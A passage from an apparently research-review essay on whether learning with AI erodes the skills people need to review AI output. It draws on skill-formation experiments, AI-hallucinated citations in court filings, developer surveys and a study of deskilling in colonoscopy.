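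AI errors may also escape experts because they don't resemble human ones. When a colleague explains a rare complication correctly, a senior doctor can reasonably assume that the colleague also knows the standard dose. An AI system may get the hard part right and the easy part wrong, so checking only the hard part is risky. This "jagged" pattern of abilities is well known, but its effect on error detection is still largely conjecture. Some AI errors do resemble human ones. The AI for Barrett's oesophagus, for example, tended to fail on the same videos that specialists found difficult.

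Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, examined how people respond to such a pattern. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with each success worth 50 cents.

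The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen the AI fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected easy failures to lower bids much more. If that result holds elsewhere, people may not treat a strange mistake on a simple task as the warning it should be.

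Participants also lowered their bids less than the drop in the AI's success rate would suggest. With a 50-cent reward, an AI that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25. Bids fell by only six cents, not 20, though participants had to write their own prompts and may have expected to do worse than the examples. Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use the AI, not the ability to catch its errors, and their participants weren't experts. Even so, people seem to adjust their behaviour less than they should to an error rate they have just seen for themselves.

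Making experts more suspicious of all AI output could also do harm. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The fact-checkers in the 2026 experiment also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, so a reviewer may well check less herself while still trusting her own view too much.

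## Does learning with AI leave people able to check it?

Most of the experienced reviewers in the experiments so far learned their work before AI could do it for them, but people entering the same occupations now may not. According to premise 3, they will then lack the knowledge needed for reviewing, because people acquire it by doing the work unaided. Several research teams have tested part of this claim by having some people practise with AI and others without it, then comparing how both groups performed without AI. The people who had practised with AI did worse in some trials and better in others.

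### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) chose a task that resembles learning on the job. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that have to do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

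Half the programmers had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The other half had only the written instructions and web search, which the first half could also use. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), reading code, and understanding the library's concepts. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because they considered them important for overseeing AI-written code.

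The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010) and equal to about three-quarters of the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual scores (Cohen's d = 0.738). The average AI user would rank about 23rd from the bottom among 100 people who worked without AI. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the usual figure of 17 may be slightly too high.

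The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 26 people in that group completed both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 in the other group. Some people spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are closest to what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They plausibly attribute the gap to the errors programmers met during the tasks. The median programmer without AI had to fix three, while the median AI user ran into one. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misusing Trio's central concepts, which the quiz then tested. This fits Bainbridge's view that understanding develops through use and feedback, since people whose code always works get little feedback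 about how it can fail.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
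| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI. Those who had it do their debugging and checking scored lowest, which is a bad sign for novices who plan to supervise an AI by asking it whether its work is right. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks why the code works may be more curious or a better programmer, and might have scored well regardless. Anthropic also says that the patterns do not establish a cause.

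Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic describes the group as "mostly junior". The participants were new only to the Trio library, so the study did not test people who had skipped foundational training in programming. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so years of general practice evidently did not make up for skipping practice with the library. That is a problem for employers who rely on senior staff to review code that uses tools those staff never learned by hand.

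The trial lasted about an hour and paid participants a flat fee of $150, with instructions to work as fast as possible. They knew that a quiz would follow, but a programmer who needed Trio for next month's project would have had much more reason to learn it.

### Losses in mathematics, reading and introductory programming

Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to foundational training, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Fan (2026) summarises the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on later exams taken without AI. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher, and their exam scores showed no statistically detectable loss. There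 may still have been a loss, but the result suggests that a teacher or employer can avoid much of the damage by changing the model's instructions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with 1,222 American adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?" After 5 to 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

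| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone after no AI | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first result probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak participants remained among the AI users. The second version selected people by a test they took before the AI was available, and the effect fell by more than half.

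These adults could already do fractions, so 15 minutes with a chatbot can hardly have stopped them from learning how. Part of the loss was that they gave up more easily. In the reading experiment, people who had used the AI skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% for the others, though the difference in skipping was not significant in the second fractions experiment. Pay didn't depend on right answers, and some participants may have lost interest once the help was gone. A reviewer who gives up on a hard check is also a problem, but an employer could fix that with a better incentive, which would not work on someone who never learned fractions.

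In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. This is only tentative support for the hint-giving tutor, because the sort of person who asks for answers may do badly anyway, even though the groups had similar scores at the start. The 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, although both had practised in much the same way. This suggests that people who ignore an AI's help evidently do well anyway.

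*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested whether beginners remembered what they had just done. The analysis covers 55 computer science students near the start of their degree, who had 30 minutes to write three short programs in C. Some used ChatGPT and the rest used Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69%. The students then answered ten questions about the exercises and their own solutions, without seeing their code. The ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so both groups forgot very little and the gap must have arisen while they worked.

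When asked two days later for a line of code from their own submission, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any, compared with 4% of the others. People can be expected to remember code they typed better than code they pasted, and a reviewer normally has the code in view. The result is more troubling when a reviewer has to notice that something is missing, because that knowledge has to come from memory. The ChatGPT users also spent 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others, so they may have learned less simply because they practised for less time. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier experiment with Python beginners in which AI help improved the programs but made no significant difference to what the learners retained, either immediately or a week later.

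### Trials in which AI helped people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial with 211 students. Those who studied with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, a gain that would move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A smaller gain remained a week later. A single study session without AI raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so most of the learning came from studying at all, and the AI added roughly a quarter to it.

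Some of the gain may come from cheating, because students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. The gain is 0.24 standard deviations without the students whom supervisors caught, and 0.15 without those who admitted breaking the rules. Supervision therefore doesn't guarantee that people follow the rules, and cheating is harder to rule out in unsupervised experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, on an online work platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The main study used screen recordings to prevent this. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use other AI tools, but undetected cheating could have made the measured losses larger or smaller, depending on which group cheated more and when.

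*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a similar gain in real courses. Classes whose instructors designed their own way of teaching with AI improved by 0.32 standard deviations relative to other classes, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams. The margin of error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, but a negative average effect looks unlikely. These trials contradict premise 3 if it means that people can learn only without AI.

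*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a similar finding from a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When outages cut staff off from their AI assistant, those who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They may have learned from its suggestions, though they had also gained experience in the meantime.

### The help on offer and the thinking people do

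Fan suggests that these results conflict because AI tools differ in the help they offer and people differ in how they use it. Researchers can randomly assign people to a system that gives answers, hints or feedback, which Fan calls the assigned condition. Each person still decides how much of the thinking to do, and Fan calls the resulting division of work between person and AI the realised allocation of cognitive work. For example, one student may click through hints until only the answer is left, while another may take a finished answer and work out why it is right.

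Both differ from the quality of the work someone produces with the AI. Fan defines learning as the change in what a person can do unaided, including after a delay and on new problems. The students in Bastani's trial who had the ordinary chatbot produced better practice work but learned less than their classmates, so better work with the AI doesn't show that its user has learned more.

Most of the results fit the idea that people learn when they keep doing the thinking. The chatbot that gave solutions caused a detectable loss, while the tutor that held them back did not. Fan reports that in Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised writing empathetic messages with an AI that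 assessed and guided their attempts, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. The AI only commented on what people wrote, so they could not have it do the practice for them.

None of these trials randomly assigned how hard people thought, though, which would be difficult to control. Fan counts three trials that randomised the type of help and calls the explanation a strong candidate that is not yet established. One of the three also contradicts the idea that more effort is always better. In it, Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. Students whose feedback only prompted them to reflect revised their work less often than students who got specific directions, and those who got both revised most often. Beginners may not know how to act on a question like "Is your argument convincing?" Revising doesn't guarantee learning, but beginners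 who don't act on feedback are unlikely to learn much.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate asking for help from giving up the thinking. Their 124 participants, all with university degrees, solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some of them could learn the position of one object in exchange for a fraction of a point. The researchers varied the size of this deduction at random. As they expected, people asked for help more often when the deduction was smaller, making 6.7 requests on average, compared with 3.3 when it was larger.

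All three groups got faster with practice between the first and last phases, which they did without help. People who never had the AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. Premise 3 predicts this order, but the evidence is weak. The difference between no help and cheap help passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). All three groups also ended up equally accurate, though people who had cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had none.

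Wu and colleagues modelled each person's improvement and found that the share of time spent working alone before asking for help predicted it, but the number of requests did not. This association fits Fan's explanation and suggests that people should try a problem before asking for help. However, motivation could also explain it, since motivated people may both try for longer and improve more.

The purpose of the session may also matter. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish quickly, whereas Contractor and Reyes's students were in a session meant for learning. A deadline gives people a reason to ask for the answer instead of the explanations they might want if they were trying to learn. If that accounts for much of the difference, results from courses will overstate what juniors learn on the job.

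### What usage data leaves out

AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, but Fan argues that these mostly don't show how AI affects learning. Fan distinguishes between a society's stock of people who already have skills and use AI to apply them, and people whose skills are still forming. Company data comes disproportionately from skilled work, and it records what people asked for and what they got, but not whether anyone can now do more or less without the AI. The trials do measure this, but with at most about 1,000 people each and only in particular settings. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap.

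The same mismatch can occur inside a company. A manager sees how much code or how many memos the staff produce with AI, but may not see who understands the work, because a junior who doesn't can produce the same memo as one who does. Output could rise for years before anyone learned that the juniors could not judge it.

Usage data shows that learners hand over a lot of work to AI. Fan cites an Anthropic report on 574,740 student conversations, of which about 47% were "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Some of those students may have studied the result afterwards, and others may have been doing routine tasks such as formatting a bibliography. The report has no data on learning outcomes, and Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing learning across a whole population.

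Online teaching platforms with built-in tests come closer to answering this question. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares mathematics problems that AI can easily solve with problems that it can't, before and after ChatGPT's release. On supervised tests, students' retention of the AI-solvable problems declined relative to the others. On unsupervised tests it rose, and the odds of a right answer went up by 85% in total, probably because students had AI answer the questions. The study was not randomised, but a general change in students or teaching is unlikely to have moved results on the two kinds of test in opposite directions. An employer who gives applicants an unsupervised test could therefore see scores rise while the applicants know less.

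### Eight years of practice on Codeforces

The trials last minutes or months, while foundational training takes years. Yao studied a longer period, using 2018 to 2025 records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website. The website rates users much as chess organisations rate players, and nothing stops them from practising with AI. Some users appear on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose supervised finals ban AI.

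The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Among 5,283 users who were not on the elite rosters, those whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, when the average gain was 300. Among 1,407 users on the rosters, the link was smaller and not statistically significant.

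The difference between the two groups was largest among people who had joined after AI coding tools appeared, and close to zero among those who had joined before 2019. Among the recent joiners who reached the collegiate finals, where AI was not allowed, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to be on teams that solved more problems (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI filter out people who use it instead of practising, leaving those who use it to practise better.

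That interpretation agrees with Fan's, but others also fit the data. The contestants who qualify may be more talented or more determined, and such people may learn well with any tool. The signs of AI use are also doubtful. They did not jump when ChatGPT came out, and recent joiners differed from early ones most on fairly hard problems, where AI help was less reliable, and hardly at all on the easiest. The analysis also excluded users who practised too little after ChatGPT's release, which removed 43% of the elite group but only about a third of the others. Yao calls the contrast between the groups suggestive, which seems right. Even if the estimate is accurate, a loss of 18 points out of 300 is modest, though a gap that widened every year could become large.

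Yao also describes a three-month trial by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers, whose work is closer to what most reviewers do. The lawyers wrote better drafts while they had AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't. Juniors who had used AI did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If so, a law firm that looked only at its juniors' average would conclude that AI had made no difference, and would not know which juniors it could trust to check a draft.

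### From unaided work to catching errors

These trials tested whether people could solve problems, recall their code or answer questions once they no longer had the AI. None measured how often the same people caught errors in AI output or flagged correct output as wrong. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest, because they ask people to find errors in code. But people answering a question about an error already know there is one, while a reviewer usually has to suspect it first.

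Judging by earlier evidence, people who lose unaided skill would probably get worse at reviewing too. Kruger and Dunning's weakest grammar students were the worst at marking other people's tests, and the radiologists in the Nature Medicine study who read X-rays well alone also read them well with AI. But a large difference in quiz scores could become a small difference in errors caught if the people who learned more don't use what they know when they review, as happened with some of the security specialists in the experiment with altered coding tools.

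A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to learn a task with an AI that gives answers, with one that gives hints, or with none, then later test how well they all catch planted errors. The errors should include structural ones as well as invented references, and the test should come weeks after the training. Most of the existing tests took place the same day. In a trial by Barcaui that Fan cites, however, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

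The AI used for the training should also make mistakes. Wu and colleagues simulated an AI that was always right, and Liu and colleagues gave theirs the solutions in advance. This made the experiments cleaner, but participants had no wrong answers to catch or learn from. People who train with a fallible AI might absorb its errors (mis-skilling), or they might be misled a few times early on and start checking its answers.

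## What has been seen so far in workplaces and courts?

Unlike planted-error experiments, where researchers know which outputs are wrong, public failures can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because errors at work become known only if a judge, a client or an intruder happens to find them. The people involved also differ in workload and supervision, which makes the effect of training hard to isolate. But these cases do show which errors get through when mistakes have real consequences, and sometimes who should have caught them.

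### Invented cases in court

The best-documented failures are court filings that cite cases an AI system made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts discuss such material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and downloaded the list two days later. The total had been 806 in mid-January, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal.

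American courts account for 1,492 of the entries. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of those, and 587 involved lawyers. The remaining 20 or so concern expert witnesses, judges, prosecutors and others.

The 2,184 entries in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* are decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed allegations. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers mention a professional sanction.

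American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by October 2026. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so these counts can't be turned into a rate. The 2026 figure would be about one in 28 filings if lawyers had prepared 10,000 with AI that year, and about one in 2,800 if they had prepared a million. Entries may have risen because lawyers became worse at checking, because they used AI more, or because judges and opponents started looking harder for errors.

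The closest available denominator, an estimate of how much AI is used in court filings, covers only people representing themselves. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* discusses a study of 1,600 of their filings, which estimated AI-generated text at 1% in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. The paper also gives good reasons to distrust those figures. They depend on software that guesses whether an AI wrote a passage, and the benchmark cited for the software's accuracy did not include legal text.

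We can't compare trained and untrained reviewers without knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. People representing themselves are mostly novices in law, but the difference between their count of 885 and the lawyers' 587 doesn't measure the effect of legal training. If they filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents as lawyers did, they would have the better record.

### Neglect and ignorance

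Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Lawyers who file invented cases have usually failed to look them up, regardless of how much law they know.

Sometimes nobody reviewed the document. In a case against Walmart in Wyoming, a lawyer asked his firm's AI platform to add case law to a draft, and eight of the nine cases in the resulting motions did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000. Vaquill reports in a separate article that the judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motions, although apparently nobody had given them the motions to review. The colleagues' training could not have helped, because they never read the draft.

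Other lawyers did not understand the tool. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the other side and the court questioned their citations, they submitted what were supposed to be copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and found that they had consciously avoided the truth, so ignorance was not the only cause.

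Pfefferkorn found in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong. A lawyer can draft briefs by hand for decades without learning this, but that training is still relevant because it should have taught her to read a case before citing it.

Some of these lawyers seem to have known the law well enough. Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that lawyers sometimes win despite the hallucinations, because they were right on the merits. In one case the article describes, the judge granted part of a lawyer's motion but fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The choice of course suggests that the judge did not think the lawyer needed to relearn the law.

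### How senior were they?

Charlotin's table does not record how long the lawyers had practised. Pfefferkorn looked up the law firms in 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Half of the firms were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers.

Firm size is a poor indicator of seniority, since a lawyer who practises alone may have started last year or be close to retirement. It may be a better indicator of supervision, because a lawyer alone has no colleague to read the draft. Even that is uncertain, because according to Pfefferkorn, small and solo practices dominate the profession, so they would make up much of the list even if they were no more careless than large firms.

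The known cases include both new and experienced lawyers. One lawyer who appears in two of Pfefferkorn's cases was admitted only in 2024. A California lawyer had practised for 14 years without discipline before she was sanctioned for false citations, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*.

Judges have made the same mistake. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) lists eight American entries for judges between the start of 2025 and late July 2026. In October 2026 an appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi whose order had cited a decision that didn't exist, misidentified the parties and relied on statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to draft the order (Dechert, *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026). Experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will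 check, but we can't tell from these examples whether juniors fail more often.

### Errors that are harder to look up

Not every error in these filings is an invented case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by LawDistrict, which sorted 3,609 errors. The last column here adds what a reviewer would have to do to catch each kind:

| Error | Share | Check needed |
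|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 53% | Search for the case |
| Real case, wrongly described | 26% | Read the decision and understand it |
| False quotation | 20% | Search the decision for the words |

So about three-quarters of the errors could be caught with just a search. Catching the other quarter required some legal knowledge, and that share may be growing. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit wrote, in a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

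The database probably also understates the errors that take the most expertise to catch. Hicks mentions AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opposing lawyer has a strong reason to expose an invented case but no reason to point out an argument that damages the side making it. Judges and Charlotin may therefore never notice structural errors of this kind.

### What software developers report

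Software has no comparable public list, so most of the evidence is developers' accounts of their own work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude, the company's AI system, in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others a light check.

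A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest. According to Anthropic, only a user with judgement and experience could have recognised the problem. This is an example of premise 2, that finding errors takes knowledge of the work, but nobody showed the proposal to junior engineers to see whether they would object.

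Some staff feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires coding skills that may fade with its use. One senior engineer mostly used Claude where they knew what the answer should look like, an ability they credited to learning programming "the hard way". A colleague said they had lost some skills but expected to regain them if needed. Others occasionally solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

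The company's logs suggest reviewers were also getting more work to judge at a time. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The logs don't record how many errors reviewers missed.

Anthropic's staff are unusual reviewers because they build the product. Their answers also weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond. The study is good evidence that experienced engineers worry about their ability to supervise AI, but it can't show that this ability has declined. The share of work they can delegate has probably changed with newer models.

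Beginners describe themselves as careful too. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil said they mainly used AI where they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. If most beginners followed this rule, untrained reviewers would be much less of a worry, because they would seldom review work they didn't understand.

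One junior developer broke the rule on a financial project by letting AI implement business logic he hadn't mastered himself. The client noticed the error, and the team had to undo the changes. The case closely matches the worry about fragile expertise, but it is one developer's account, and a senior colleague who didn't know the client's business logic might also have missed the error.

The others may not have been as strict as they said. Several also described using AI to finish tasks in programming languages they hadn't mastered, or to connect libraries they had never used. Nearly all agreed that AI makes people dependent, though nearly all denied becoming dependent themselves. The researchers recruited most of the 13 through their own contacts and didn't watch any of them work.

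Their accounts also suggest that seniors may be losing a way to spot gaps in a beginner's knowledge. In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because they got that from AI. They asked about company conventions and overall design instead. These are arguably better questions, but a senior who hears only those may not discover that the junior can't explain the code.

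### Thousands of opinions about code review

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. They used a language model to label the claims in each one, then worked out by hand how practitioners think these claims are related.

Many practitioners believe that the ability to review code depends on the ability to write it. They argue that as AI writes more code, people program less and have more to review, so they skim, learn less from each review, and do the next one worse. Others say that carefully reviewing AI code teaches people to spot subtle bugs. If so, reviewing would partly replace the practice they lose to AI.

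The study shows that these ideas are widespread among people who write about code review, and it states them clearly enough to test. It doesn't show that they are true, because bloggers repeat one another, some sell review tools, and an AI may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues themselves call the result a proposed theory that hasn't been validated.

They also examined public projects on GitHub, where developers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests". In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written ones. This is encouraging if the problem is neglect, because people can evidently start reviewing AI code after a period of accepting it without review.

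But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Someone who overlooked a requirement when giving the instructions may well overlook it again when reading the result. A record of a review also doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

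Developers say they fear losing skills, but one study tried to measure such a loss in doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

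The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Their measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. (This differs from a reviewer's detection rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed.)

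| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the patients were alike, the doctors went from finding adenomas in 28 of every 100 people to 22. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure to AI made the doctors less able or less motivated to search for adenomas without it.

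Other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same months, so it can't rule out that detection was falling anyway.

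The last row of the table is hard to explain by lost skill alone. In most trials, this kind of AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but these doctors found fewer with it than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their own searching may have deteriorated so much that the AI only partly made up for it. Heavier workloads or different patients may also have lowered both of the later rates.

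Three months is also a short time to lose a skill developed over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for a highlight on the screen, so they searched less carefully when they worked without AI. That would still harm patients, but it might be quicker to reverse. Repeating the study in clinics that introduced AI at different times could show whether the drop occurs after each clinic introduces AI or at the same time in all of them.

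Even if the AI caused the whole drop, this would be deskilling, because these doctors had learned to find adenomas before the AI arrived. The study doesn't directly test never-skilling. If experts need regular practice to keep searching well, trainees probably need it to learn how. But trainees might also learn from the AI's highlights what an adenoma looks like, which experts already know.

### Are training places shrinking?

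People can also miss foundational training because nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses payroll records to track young Americans' employment. Its August 2026 update found no widespread displacement of workers by AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

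The gap is relative, so it doesn't mean that employers dismissed 19% of their juniors. If employment rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, the gap would be 19%, although exposed jobs had fallen by only 11%. Employers can also produce such a gap without dismissing anyone, by not replacing juniors who leave or age out of the group.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can also be done from home. Beginners learn a lot from colleagues who sit near them, so employers whose senior staff work from home may find juniors harder to train and hire fewer of them. This would reduce hiring of the same age group in much the same occupations, even if AI had no effect.

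In the original 2025 version of the study, the pattern remained when the economists left out occupations suited to remote work. This suggests that remote work isn't the whole explanation. But leaving out those occupations also removes many of the jobs in which AI is most useful, so the test can't show how much of the gap each cause explains.

Most of the Brazilian juniors agreed that it had become harder to get a first job. Two blamed AI directly, while three described a generally tight market. Bastos and Ribeiro point out that entry-level hiring in technology was also shrinking for economic reasons unrelated to AI.

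A fall in junior hiring doesn't by itself show that beginners now do less of the work unaided (premise 4). If employers hire half as many juniors but train them as before, there will be fewer qualified reviewers in ten years, though each may be as good as today's. The danger is that employers then fill the shortage with people who never had the training.

A survey of summer associates, the law students whom American firms take on for a few months, reveals a little more than payroll records about what juniors do all day. Hicks reports that 96% of them said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the figure doesn't distinguish students who have AI draft a whole memo from those who write it themselves and then ask AI to proofread it.

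## Can tests, tools or other AI systems make up for missing knowledge?

If fewer people learn the work itself, employers could give untrained reviewers better aids, but these have to supply the knowledge the reviewers lack. A spelling checker does this well because it contains a dictionary, and a bad speller can use it about as well as an editor can. But a basic one won't flag "form" where the writer meant "from", so someone who knows what the writer meant still has to read the page.

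### Looking up references and running tests

The simplest automatic check looks up every reference in a database. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues did this for nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz's team used AI to distinguish invented references from badly formatted ones, so a publisher could plausibly run the same check on everything it receives. A novice with this tool should catch invented references as well as a professor, but the tool won't show whether a real reference supports the claim it's cited for.

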